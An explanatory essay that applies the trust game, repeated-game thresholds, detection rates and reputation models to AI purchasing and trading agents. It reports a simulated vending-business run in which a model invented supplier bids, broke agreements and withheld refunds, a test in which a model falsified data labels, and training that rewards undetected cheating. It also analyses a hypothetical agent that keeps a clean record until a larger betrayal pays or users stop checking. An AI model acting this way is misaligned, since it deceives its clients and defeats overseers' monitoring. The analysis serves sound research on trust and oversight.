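# How robots and AI agents can earn trust by keeping faith when betrayal would pay

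## What does it mean to trust a machine that could gain by betraying you?

An artificial agent is a robot or computer program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. People rely on such agents to drive cars and, more recently, to buy and sell for them, and some agents now rely on other agents. Whoever relies on an agent becomes vulnerable to it. Economists, roboticists and AI researchers study when relying on an agent is sensible. The hard case for all of them is an agent that would benefit itself, or whoever it acts for, by betraying those who rely on it.

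Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is a small real example. In this trial, the AI company set up a week-long classified-ads market for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a budget of $100 and an agent running on Claude, the company's language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to converse and follow instructions). After a short interview about what its client wanted, the agent posted listings, haggled with other agents and closed deals without going back to the client for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees then met and swapped the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

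A client of such an agent may worry that it lacks the competence to bargain well, or that it lacks the integrity to bargain for the client when cheating pays. An agent without integrity might, for instance, take a commission from the seller and overpay with the client's money. Temptation affects only integrity. An agent that lacks the skill to get a good price gains nothing by failing, and a larger reward for success would not give it the skill. But an agent that could get the good price and takes the commission instead does so because the commission is worth more, so its conduct depends on what each option pays.

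Clients may find it hard to tell incompetence from betrayal by looking at results. Anthropic secretly gave some employees a weaker model in parallel runs of the market. The stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65 in one run, and the weaker model sold it to the same buyer for $38 in another. Yet the employees rated the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale of fairness. The weaker model lost the owner $27 through lack of skill, but the owner would have received the same $38 if an agent had sold cheaply in return for a kickback.

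### The trust game

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, isolate the problem of integrity in a model called the trust game. One party, the truster, decides whether to rely on the other, the trustee. If the truster does, the trustee either keeps faith by doing what the truster relied on it to do, or defects by betraying that trust for its own gain. The trustee is always able to do the task, so its competence is never in doubt.

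| What happens | Truster receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---:|---:|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, and the trustee keeps faith | 10 | 10 |
| Trust, and the trustee defects | −5 | 15 |

Four letters label these payoffs. T, the betrayal payoff, is the 15 the trustee receives by defecting. R, for reward, is the 10 each side receives when the trustee keeps faith. P, for punishment, is the 0 each side receives when they don't interact, though the name fits other games better. S, the "sucker's payoff", is the −5 the truster receives when the trustee defects. The temptation is T minus R, which is 5 here.

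Suppose the two sides meet once and the trustee cares only about its own payoff. Once it holds the truster's money, it will defect, because defecting pays 15 and keeping faith pays 10. The truster can foresee this and stays away, preferring 0 to a loss of 5. Both get 0, though each could have had 10. Promising to keep faith doesn't help, because defecting would still pay more. The trustee's freedom to defect therefore hurts the trustee too, since it would have earned 10 from a truster who felt safe.

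Game theorists call this solution the subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of plans in which every choice is the best available at the point where it would arise. It assumes the truster is sure of the trustee's motives. If the truster instead thinks the trustee will keep faith with probability p, trusting is worth 10p − 5(1 − p), which is positive when p is above one third. In general, the threshold is (P − S)/(R − S), a special case of a formula that *Committing to interdependence* (Razin and Feigh, 2021) derives for trust between people and robots. A truster with more to lose needs more confidence, and evidence about the trustee matters because it changes p.

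Experimenters often let the truster choose how much to risk. Berg and colleagues (1995) introduced this version, called the investment game, and language models have since played it in *Social Priors* (2026). In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025), people received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to an AI system. The experimenters tripled the points sent, and the system then decided how many to return. A person who sent all 100 would finish with 150 if the system split the 300 evenly, and with none if it kept them all. The experimenters told people that the system was motivated to maximise its own points. Anyone who believed this and reasoned as in the last two paragraphs would have sent nothing, so the number of points a person sent could serve as a measure of trust.

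In the trust game only the trustee has anything to gain by cheating. The truster's best result is 10, and the only way to get it is for the trustee to keep faith. The Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known game about cooperation, differs because both sides face the temptation. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. With the same payoffs, and A's listed first, it looks like this:

| | B keeps faith | B defects |
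|---|---:|---:|
| **A keeps faith** | 10, 10 | −5, 15 |
| **A defects** | 15, −5 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps faith, A gets 15 by defecting and 10 by keeping faith. If B defects, A gets 0 by defecting and −5 by keeping faith. A therefore gets 5 more by defecting, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so two self-interested players both defect and get 0 each. A client and a purchasing agent are in something like the trust game. Two trading agents are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each must send goods before seeing what the other has sent.

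### What trust is for

In *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, Benjamin Kuipers (2018), a roboticist at the University of Michigan, adopts Rousseau and colleagues' definition of trust as an intention "to accept vulnerability" because one expects well of the other party's intentions or behaviour. Kuipers argues that a society gains resources when its members cooperate, but that cooperating makes them vulnerable to one another and so requires trust. In his view, societies use morality, law and convention to discourage people from exploiting that vulnerability, and they teach good behaviour in order to secure the gains from cooperation.

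His simplest example is the road. When people could drive anywhere on it, everyone had to go slowly, and jams and accidents still happened. Once drivers could count on each other to keep to one side, everyone travelled faster and more safely, though each became more vulnerable to the rare driver who swerved across.

In a later essay, *Trust and Cooperation* (2022), Kuipers marks some boundaries. If a credible threat of punishment removes all risk of exploitation, the resulting cooperation is coerced and involves no trust in his sense. People also speak of trusting a rope or a sensor, and he treats this as a related but different use of the word. The payoff table makes the difference plain: a rope can snap, but there is no 15 in it for the rope. (Kuipers also thinks that agents which only maximise their own payoff destroy trust, an argument about how to design them.)

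If trust is accepted vulnerability, we can look for it in the precautions a truster skips. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring, which separates it from cooperation, since a party can cooperate while watching its partner closely. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to teams of language-model agents, counting how often an agent uses part of a limited budget to verify a teammate's work. Some models may be cautious with every teammate, so the experimenters compare each model with a copy that has no memory of earlier games. If the model reduces its checking more than the copy does, the difference is a sign of trust built through experience.

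### Two research fields and one word

Roboticists have mostly studied trust without asking what a robot would gain by betraying people. Razin and Feigh describe two bodies of research on trust that grew up over three decades with little contact. Researchers in human–robot interaction treat trust as an attitude that comes in degrees and has several dimensions. They measure it largely with questionnaires that ask whether people find a robot able, familiar, easy to understand, and well-meaning. Game theorists treat trust as a yes-or-no decision made under a certain pattern of payoffs, and leave out ability and familiarity.

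Razin and Feigh list four conditions for this pattern. The truster does worse if betrayed than by staying away (−5 against 0), but better if the trustee keeps faith (10 against 0). The trustee gains more by betraying than by keeping faith (15 against 10), but prefers keeping faith to not being relied on at all (10 against 0).

Razin and Feigh want to drop the third condition, temptation. In their example, a driver must decide whether to let a car drive itself. The car, or its maker, gets 30 if the trip goes well and −50 if the car fails, since a failure hurts sales and reputation, so neither would gain by betraying the driver. They also wrote 34 everyday scenarios of reliance on people and machines, from a stranger watching one's luggage to a robot giving directions in a fire. In seven of them, the situation itself implied that the trustee did better by keeping faith. They conclude that temptation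 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trust game.

This seems right as a point about the word "trust". People do rely on machines that have no reason to let them down, and they can be badly hurt when those machines break. But the self-driving car's "betrayal" is a malfunction, so the example is again about competence. Razin and Feigh add that temptation has a correlation of −0.96 with the game-theoretic advice to trust, which they see as a "deep internal contradiction" in the standard theory. But a strong negative correlation seems almost inevitable, because given their first two conditions, backward reasoning recommends trusting when the trustee has no temptation and staying away when it has one. The theory doesn't explain why people trust even when the trustee is tempted.

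Razin and Feigh reanalysed games from an earlier competition in which 116 business students played for money, with a new partner each time, and kept those that met the first two conditions. The self-interested solution accounted for 75.3% of the variance in whether trusters trusted and 97.6% of the variance in whether trustees kept faith. In other words, trustees mostly kept faith when it paid and defected when it didn't, while trusters followed their payoffs less closely. These trustees were human. Razin and Feigh's second experiment did include machines, but a programmed rule made the trustee's choices, so it shows how people decide to rely on a machine, not whether machines deserve that trust.

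### Whose payoff is it?

A student who defects keeps the 15, but it is less obvious who receives it when the trustee is software. Kuipers wrote in 2018 that if a robot loses opportunities through bad conduct, only the humans involved (its designer, maker or owner) care. Razin and Feigh likewise allow the robot's payoffs to belong to its owners, makers, designers or insurers. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) expect machines to act often on behalf of particular people while affecting others, and they say that problems of trust, deception and commitment arise when motives are mixed.

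One source of temptation is the owner's profit. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* warns of shopping agents that steer buyers towards more expensive or sponsored goods while appearing to give neutral advice. Such an agent would be loyal to someone other than the shopper. The law already addresses this problem in human agents. An estate agent, for example, may not represent both the seller, who wants a high price, and the buyer, who wants a low one. How far such duties will apply to software is unsettled. At a conference that Fortune's *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026) covered in June, a panellist named liability for what shopping agents do as one of the big unsolved questions. Engineers have meanwhile worked on limiting the damage. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* describes digitally signed mandates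 that set out what an agent may do, together with a single-purpose payment credential that replaces the client's credit card. These measures limit how much the shopper can lose, but they do little to stop an agent that stays within its mandate from picking the product that earns its owner the most.

The temptation can also come from a goal that someone gave the agent, even if nobody personally profits. Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, puts a language model in charge of a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. In its second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the model's score is its money balance at the end of the year, and customers sometimes demand refunds. Every refund it pays lowers the score. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in a competitive run, Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids, broke agreements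 with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. This was a simulation, and a model might act differently with real customers. Still, the run had a clear T and R, both measured by the score.

Training can have the same effect without any instruction to make money. Developers train many agents by reinforcing whatever behaviour gets a high score. If cheating got a higher score during training and the scorer missed it, the training favoured cheating, so even an honest owner may have a dishonest agent.

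In *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025) argue that a robot can disappoint people but cannot strictly betray them. They draw on the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between disappointment and betrayal, and read betrayal as requiring both self-interest and an intention to harm. On this view, what people place in robots is closer to reliance than to trust. They may be right about the moral notion of betrayal, although an intention to harm seems a lot to require even of humans, since an embezzler usually wants the money and would be happy if nobody suffered. Betrayal in the trust game requires only that the agent can either keep faith or defect, and that it chooses according to a payoff that is higher for defecting. Wacquez and colleagues also note that people often react to a robot's breach much as they would to a person's.

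The remedies for the one-round result work by making defection lead to losses later, so their effect depends on which payoff the agent's behaviour follows. Under direct reciprocity, a party treats its partner according to how that partner has treated it, as when a cheated client takes the next order elsewhere. Under indirect reciprocity, it treats a partner according to how that partner has treated others, so people who have only heard about the cheating stay away too. The prospect of losing business deters an agent that follows its owner's long-run profit, but not one that follows a score that closes at the end of the task, because the loss comes after the score is final.

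## When does repeated dealing make honesty pay?

Suppose a client plans to use the same purchasing agent every week, but will stop using it for good if it cheats her. If the agent cheats, it loses her future business. Whether that loss is large enough to keep it honest depends on how much it would gain by cheating, how much it gains each week by staying honest, and how much it values later gains compared with immediate ones.

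### How much the future has to count

That weight is the continuation factor, written δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1. A payoff of 10 is worth 10δ today if it comes in the next round, 10δ² if it comes in the round after that, and so on. δ falls below 1 if the trustee is impatient or if the two sides may not meet again. If there is a 90% chance of another round, and the trustee values next round's payoff at 95% of the same payoff today, δ is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86.

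Let the truster follow a simple rule: trust in every round until the first betrayal, and never again after it. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. With the payoffs from the first section (T = 15, R = 10, P = 0), a trustee that always keeps faith receives

10 + 10δ + 10δ² + … = 10/(1 − δ).

A trustee that defects receives 15 now and 0 in every later round. Keeping faith is at least as good when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15, that is, when δ is at least 1/3.

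The same steps work for any payoffs. Keeping faith is worth R/(1 − δ), and defecting is worth T now plus P in every later round, so the trustee keeps faith if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and rearranging gives the threshold:

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

The numerator is the temptation, and the denominator is the drop from the betrayal payoff to the payoff without trust. Planning to defect later doesn't avoid the condition, because the trustee will face the same comparison then.

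| Betrayal payoff (T) | Lowest δ at which the trustee keeps faith | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 100 |

In the last column, δ is only the chance of another round. The relationship then lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, counting the present one. Since P is 0 here, the trustee keeps faith if its honest earnings over that average number of rounds at least match the payoff from one betrayal.

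The table also gives the largest betrayal payoff that honesty can match at a given δ. At a δ of 0.8, honesty from now on is worth 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. A single opportunity worth more than 50 makes betrayal more profitable, even if every other round offers only 15. An agent might handle hundreds of small purchases honestly and cheat on the first large one without any change in its motives. A client can protect herself by handling the large purchase herself and going back to the agent afterwards, but only if she knows in advance which purchases will be tempting.

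A trustee is also harder to deter from defecting if it can manage tolerably well without the truster. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of cooperation among language-model agents, uses a trust game in which the trustee gets 20 by defecting, 10 by keeping faith and 4 when neither side cooperates. The threshold is (20 − 10)/(20 − 4), or 0.625. It would be 0.5 if the trustee got nothing when neither side cooperated.

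All this assumes that the truster would actually stay away. Her threat is at least consistent, because if she expects the trustee to defect from then on, she gets 0 by staying away and −5 by trusting. But she gives up 10 a round by ending the relationship, so she may be tempted to forgive, and a trustee that expects forgiveness has less reason to keep faith. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players can make the same threat, and each faces the same threshold.

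### The folk theorem

Honesty above the threshold is one case of a broader result, the folk theorem. If a game has no known end and the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of average payoffs that the game can produce can be sustained in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than it could guarantee itself alone. In an equilibrium, no player gains by departing from its plan while the others stick to theirs. In the trust game the truster can guarantee herself 0 by staying away, so an arrangement that gives each side 10 a round qualifies.

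The theorem shows that honesty can last, but not that it will develop. Mutual distrust is also an equilibrium. If the truster never trusts, and the trustee would defect whenever trusted, neither can do better by changing only its own plan. This holds even at a δ of 0.99, so two very patient parties can be stuck with payoffs of 0 forever.

Lopsided arrangements can last too. If the trustee cheats every third round, the truster still averages (10 + 10 − 5)/3, or 5 a round, which is better than nothing. She may accept this if both are patient enough and the alternative is no dealing at all. Similarly, a purchasing agent could take occasional kickbacks, as long as the client is still better off using it. A high δ can make full honesty worthwhile for the trustee, but the two sides still have to reach it through expectations, habit, or one side's insistence.

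### When both sides know the last round

Now suppose the client announces that she will make ten purchases and then retire the agent. In the tenth round the agent has no future trust to lose, so it would cheat, and the client, foreseeing this, won't use it. The agent then has nothing to lose by cheating in the ninth round, because the client won't trust it in the tenth whatever it does, so she won't use it in the ninth either. The same reasoning removes trust from every earlier round, back to the first, and would do so even if she had announced a thousand purchases.

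The argument assumes the client is certain that the agent cares only about its own payoff, and it can fail if she has even a little doubt. It also assumes that both sides reason all the way back from the last dealing to the first.

An uncertain end removes the starting point of the argument. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) writes that players who don't know when the game will end have reason to cooperate because of the "shadow of the future". Tewolde and colleagues create this uncertainty by tossing a biased coin after every round to decide whether there will be another. If the chance of another round is always 80%, no round is certain to be the last, and the trustee keeps faith for any betrayal payoff up to 50. Such a relationship lasts only five rounds on average, yet it can support trust where a thousand rounds with a known end cannot.

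A vague end date doesn't keep the agent honest if there is a known last possible round. If the client says she will stop somewhere between the fifth purchase and the tenth, the tenth is still the last one if they get that far, and the unravelling starts there. Another round has to remain likely at every point. The trustee's uncertainty protects the truster. If the agent finds out that it is on its final job and the client doesn't know, she trusts it as usual and it takes the 15.

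### Betrayals that go unnoticed

So far we have assumed that the truster notices every betrayal immediately. Clients of real agents may not, as the fairness ratings in Anthropic's staff market suggest.

Suppose the truster notices a betrayal only half the time, and never finds out about the others. Cheating once still gains the trustee 5. Previously it cost the trustee all its later earnings, which are worth 10δ/(1 − δ). Now it costs them only with probability one half, so the trustee keeps faith if

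5 ≤ ½ × 10δ/(1 − δ).

This requires a δ of at least 1/2, up from 1/3. If betrayal is detected with probability q, the threshold is (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)].

With δ fixed at 0.8, the trustee's future earnings are worth 40. If betrayal is always detected, those earnings outweigh any temptation up to 40, so the arrangement withstands a betrayal payoff of 50. If it is detected only half the time, the expected loss is 20, and the largest betrayal payoff the arrangement can withstand falls to 30. At that detection rate, deterring a betrayal worth 50 would require a δ of 0.89, which means an average of nine rounds instead of five.

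Delayed detection does at least as much damage, because an agent that is going to lose the client's trust anyway has no reason to stop at one betrayal. If it can cheat n times before the client finds out, the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If the client checks the accounts after every ten purchases, the minimum δ rises from 0.33 to 0.90 at a betrayal payoff of 15, and from 0.80 to 0.98 at a payoff of 50.

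False alarms also weaken the deterrent, because they make honesty worth less. If the client mistakes one honest purchase in ten for a betrayal and leaves, even an honest agent will soon lose her. At a δ of 0.8, the value of always keeping faith drops from 50 to about 36, which lowers the largest betrayal payoff that the arrangement can withstand. A suspicious client can therefore end up with a less honest agent than a more tolerant client would.

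### Axelrod's tournaments

Grim trigger is only one way to respond to betrayal. A player who doesn't know its partner's rule needs a rule that does well against many others, and the folk theorem doesn't identify one. To look for one, Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked specialists to send in computer programs for the repeated game and made the programs play one another.

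Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the program with the most points over all its matches won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would get 600 points each, and two that always defected would get 200.

Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won and was the simplest of the fourteen entries. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

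The entrants knew that each match would last 200 rounds, so by the backward argument every match should have ended with 200 points a side, but the top eight programs scored close to 600 against one another. The known ending did have a small effect on the scores. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints them, and the runner-up beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595. That result would be expected if the runner-up cooperated for 198 rounds and defected in the last two. Each program would have earned 594 points from the first 198 rounds, and the last two would have given the runner-up 5 and 1 and tit-for-tat 0 and 1.

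Axelrod's second tournament, reported in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), had 62 entrants, who could study the results of the first. This time Axelrod hid the length of the matches, which he drew from a distribution in which each round had a 0.00346 chance of being the last. That made δ about 0.997, far above the threshold of 0.5 that his payoffs imply. Tit-for-tat won again. Axelrod credited its success to four qualities: it is never the first to defect, it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily work out what it is doing.

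Critics have since argued that tit-for-tat's victories depended heavily on which other programs entered. Rapoport and colleagues point out that in the first tournament, two programs outside the top eight largely determined the ranking within it. Against one of them, Downing, tit-for-tat scored 597 points and the third-placed program scored 158. They also replayed the tournament in two stages, dividing the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and sending each group's winner to a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these replays, while the original runner-up won 30% and the sixth-placed program won 25%.

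The sixth-placed program also beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, so both had apparently learned to cheat at the very end. Once the replays had filtered out most of the uncooperative programs, a few points from the last two rounds could decide the final. I think this result reflects the last-round problem more than a defect in tit-for-tat.

Rapoport and colleagues make two further criticisms. The first is that tit-for-tat would have come last if matches won had counted instead of points, because it can never outscore its partner. This matters little here, since a trustee that wants to earn as much as possible has no reason to care whether its partner earns more. The second criticism, about payoffs, is more serious. They cite a 1960s experiment in which people played seven versions of the game, and cooperation ranged from 77.4% down to 26.8%. It was lowest in a version with T = 50, R = 1 and P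 = −1, for which the δ threshold is 0.96.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, restored the tournament's surviving code and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays. Most of the others went to a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third. Both benefited from a cooperative field. Programs in the tournament cooperated in 75% of their moves, and Knight and colleagues think that many entrants had designed theirs to work well with tit-for-tat after seeing it win the first tournament.

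Tit-for-tat still won most of the time when Knight and colleagues added between one and four newer programs. Its share of wins ranged from about 61% with three newcomers to about 85% with one. It lost when they added all 209 available programs. In that field of 272, Borufsen's program was the best of the original entries, in 16th place. Researchers had trained most of the programs above it by automated search instead of writing the rules by hand. The trained programs cooperated with one another but seem to have exploited weaker opponents. Tit-for-tat also lost its lead in the original field when Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of moves at random, as a crude model of mistakes.

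The game theorist Ken Binmore goes further in his review of Axelrod's book *The Complexity of Cooperation*. Axelrod had also simulated evolution among the 63 programs, letting the more successful ones multiply. Tit-for-tat became the most common survivor, but made up only about a sixth of the population. When the researcher Linster tried all the possible starting mixtures, tit-for-tat finished first in only about a quarter of them. When he started instead from the 26 simplest possible programs, grim trigger usually took more than half the population, though it never forgives. Binmore concludes that retaliation is the only quality on Axelrod's list that is really necessary, and that someone other than the victim can do the retaliating. This fits the derivation above, in which the trustee keeps faith because a betrayal would lose it future trust. Binmore credits Axelrod with showing how evolution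 might select one equilibrium out of the many that the folk theorem allows.

### What raises or lowers δ for a machine

Machines can deal very often, which makes impatience almost irrelevant. An owner who discounts money at 10% a year has a δ of 0.91 between annual deals and 0.998 between weekly ones. For a busy trading agent, δ therefore depends mostly on the chance of meeting the same partner again.

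Frequent dealing helps much less if detection stays slow. If the weekly client audits her agent once a year, it can cheat 52 times before she finds out, which brings δⁿ back to about 0.91 (0.998⁵²). She is then no better protected than if they dealt once a year, so she has to audit more often to benefit from dealing more often.

A long service life raises δ as long as the machine keeps dealing with the same people. A robot with a 1% chance of going out of service after each job has a δ of 0.99, high enough to keep it honest when a betrayal is worth 1,000. Dafoe and colleagues imagine a driver who is blocking the cars behind while waiting for a parking space, and who would let them pass if their drivers could commit to not taking it. Two self-driving cars in this position may each last fifteen years and still never meet again, so the δ between them is close to 0. Other cars from the same makers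 will meet many times, but that helps only if drivers hold one car's conduct against the rest of its make.

Easy replacement can encourage or discourage honesty. A client who can easily switch agents loses little by leaving, so her threat to leave is more believable. But if she is 20% likely to switch after any job because a better model has come out, δ can't be higher than 0.8, however honest the agent has been. She would get more honesty by promising to stay with an agent that keeps faith. Replacement by the owner is more clearly harmful, since an owner who can replace a disgraced agent with a new one under another name may lose very little.

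A planned shutdown creates a last round if the agent is guided by a payoff that ends when it is shut down. Hiding the date helps only if the agent can't work it out. If the agent is guided instead by its owner's long-run profit, and clients blame the owner for what the agent did, the shutdown changes little, because the owner will still want their business afterwards.

The vending-machine test described in the first section has the less favourable arrangement, because a refund on the final day can't bring back a customer in time to raise the score. Running the test for ten years would only postpone the problem. The test could instead keep the score open for a month after the last sale and deduct any refunds still owed, so that refusing a refund on the final day would lower the score.

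## What does a clean record prove?

A client whose purchasing agent has handled a hundred orders honestly may feel ready to trust it with a bigger one. Whether she should depends on whether the agent is steadfast, keeping faith whatever the temptation, or calculating, keeping faith unless betrayal would gain it more. At a δ of 0.8, staying honest is worth 50 to a calculating agent, so it defects only when the betrayal payoff is higher than that. If none of the hundred orders offered more than 15 for betrayal, either kind of agent would have handled them all honestly.

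Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For two possibilities it reads:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the agent is steadfast ÷ chance of the evidence if it is calculating).

At a betrayal payoff of 15, both kinds are certain to keep faith, so each clean round multiplies the client's odds by 1. If the client starts at even odds, they stay even however many clean rounds follow.

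If the betrayal payoff rises to 60, a calculating agent would gain by defecting, though it might sometimes hold back, perhaps because it suspects the client is watching this order closely. If it defects 30% of the time, its chance of getting through five such rounds without defecting is 0.7⁵, or 0.168. A steadfast agent is certain to get through them. After five clean rounds, the odds that the agent is steadfast become 1 to 0.168, or about 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

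| Record | Chance of it if steadfast | Chance of it if calculating | Probability that the agent is steadfast |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 clean rounds at 15 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 clean rounds at 60 | 1 | 0.168 | 86% |
| 13 clean rounds at 60 | 1 | 0.010 | 99% |
| 5 rounds at 60 that look clean to a client who misses half of all betrayals | 1 | 0.444 | 69% |

The starting odds matter too. A client who thinks that only one agent in ten is steadfast would be just 40% confident that an agent is steadfast after five clean rounds at 60. But a single betrayal shows that the agent isn't steadfast, whatever the starting odds, because a steadfast agent never defects.

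A probability of 86% is too low if a betrayal on the next, much larger order would cost the client 100 and an honest deal would still gain her 10. By the formula from the first section, she would need 100/110, or 91%. Assuming that a calculating agent would be sure to cheat on the large order, reaching that level would take seven clean rounds at 60 instead of five.

### The rule of three

To use Bayes' rule, the client has to say how often a calculating agent would defect, which she may have no way of knowing. Statisticians have a rougher rule that needs no such guess. If an agent fails in a fraction f of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

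n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If a system fails at rate f, the chance of n clean independent trials in a row is (1 − f)^n. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so this chance falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. That value is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, since with any higher rate a clean run of n trials would happen less than one time in twenty. The bound is about 3% after a hundred clean trials and 0.03% after ten thousand, which still allows 300 failures in a million uses.

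The bound holds only for trials of the same kind. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with a new language model in September, describes a test by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, in which the model could falsify data labels during a simulated research task. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs. In another 20,000 runs, which differed only in that the prompt also explained what harm inaccurate data would do, the model falsified nothing. By the rule of three, those clean runs put its failure rate below 0.015%, but its rate without the explanation was 0.17%, eleven times as high.

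A small test would probably have missed the problem. At a failure rate of 0.17%, there is an 84% chance of seeing no failures in a hundred runs.

### An agent that waits for a larger prize

So far, the calculating agent has weighed each temptation separately. An agent that plans will also consider how a clean record could benefit it later.

Suppose an agent can gain 60 by betraying its client on this week's order, which would end the relationship. If this order goes well, the client will place another next week on which betrayal would gain 1,000. Waiting yields 10 now and 1,000 next week, which is worth 800 today at a δ of 0.8, so the agent waits. It would wait even if the large order were unlikely, because permanent honesty is already worth 50, only 10 less than betraying now, and a 1.3% chance that next week's order is the large one makes up the difference.

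This agent is as certain as a steadfast one to complete five clean rounds at 60, so the client's odds return to even. She learns from a temptation only if the agent doesn't expect that resisting it will earn a larger one. This is awkward because people often study an agent's record to decide whether to trust it with something bigger. Clean rounds at 60 would count as evidence again if the client announced that she would handle every larger order herself.

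### Why a small doubt can sustain trust

Economists have studied agents like this since the 1980s and found that their planning can benefit whoever trusts them. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) traces the approach to 1982 papers by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson. Those papers showed that a little uncertainty about a player's character can restore cooperation in the early rounds, even when both sides know which round is the last.

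Suppose ten clients each play the trust game once with an agent, in a known order, and each can see how it treated the earlier clients. With the payoffs from the first section, a client relies on the agent if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that it will keep faith. A calculating agent will cheat the tenth client, so she relies on it only if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that it is steadfast.

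If clients are that confident, the agent has a reason to treat the ninth client well. Cheating her would bring it 15 and then nothing, while keeping faith would bring 10 now and 15 from the tenth client.

If clients are less confident, the calculating agent cheats the ninth client some of the time, just often enough that a clean ninth round would raise the probability that the agent is steadfast to one third. By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of good conduct in that round is then three times the probability, before the round, that the agent is steadfast. The ninth client will therefore rely on the agent if she thinks that probability is at least one ninth. The required probability falls by a factor of three with each earlier round, so the first of the ten clients will rely on the agent if she thinks it has at least a 1 in 59,049 chance of being steadfast.

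Yet the clients learn very little from this good behaviour. If they start by thinking the agent is 10% likely to be steadfast, a calculating agent will always keep faith in the first seven rounds to protect its reputation. A steadfast agent would do the same, so after seven clean dealings the eighth client should still put the probability at 10%. She is right to rely on the agent anyway, because it still has a reputation to protect and will keep faith with her nine times out of ten.

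Fudenberg and Levine applied the idea in 1989 to dealings with no known end, where mutual distrust could otherwise last forever. Cripps and colleagues explain that uncertainty about a patient agent's type sets a minimum on what the agent earns in any equilibrium.

Suppose clients start with a 1% belief that the agent is steadfast, and everyone sees how it behaves each round, even when a client refuses to rely on it. A client refuses only if she thinks the agent is less than one-third likely to behave well. If it then behaves well anyway, the probability that it is steadfast more than triples. After four refusals, that probability has passed 3%, 9%, 27% and then 81%, and no client refuses again. An agent that always imitates a steadfast one therefore loses at most four rounds of business. With a δ of 0.99, its discounted average is at least 9.6 per round, out of a possible 10.

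This argument can fail in an ordinary trust game, because an agent that nobody hires has no chance to behave better than clients expect. It may have to start with jobs so small that clients hardly mind the risk, but good conduct reveals the least in those jobs.

### Why reputations fade

In these calculations, clients see exactly what the agent did. Cripps and colleagues studied what happens when clients see only an imperfect sign of it. A late delivery, for instance, could result from neglect or bad luck. They proved that in this case a calculating agent can't keep a steadfast agent's reputation for ever, because its clients will almost surely find out that it is calculating.

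The proof starts by supposing clients are certain that even a calculating agent will keep faith this week. They would then blame any late delivery on bad luck, so the agent could neglect this week's order without hurting its reputation. A calculating agent must therefore defect at least some of the time, and over many rounds clients can recognize it because it delivers late more often than a faithful agent would.

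The better an agent's reputation, the less a small betrayal damages it. Suppose a complaint follows 10% of honest deals and 40% of dishonest ones. A client who is 99.99% sure that her agent is steadfast hears a complaint. Even if she believes that a calculating agent would certainly have cheated her, she remains 99.96% sure. One betrayal has barely reduced her trust, so the agent has every reason to try another, but repeated complaints eventually erode that trust.

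The result, which Cripps and colleagues published in its final form in 2004, is compatible with Fudenberg and Levine's floor. The floor applies to average earnings counted from the first round, and the fading may come so late that it hardly affects that average. But it matters a great deal to clients who arrive late, who will have seen the longest record.

Cripps and colleagues suggest that a reputation can last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty, for example if the agent's type can change over time. A software update might turn a steadfast agent into a calculating one, or the reverse, so a sensible client would give less weight to conduct from before the update. The agent would then have a reason to go on proving itself, but much of the record the client has collected would be out of date.

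### Users who stop checking

The clients in these models study every round, but real users tend to relax once things have gone well for a while. An agent could wait until then to betray them.

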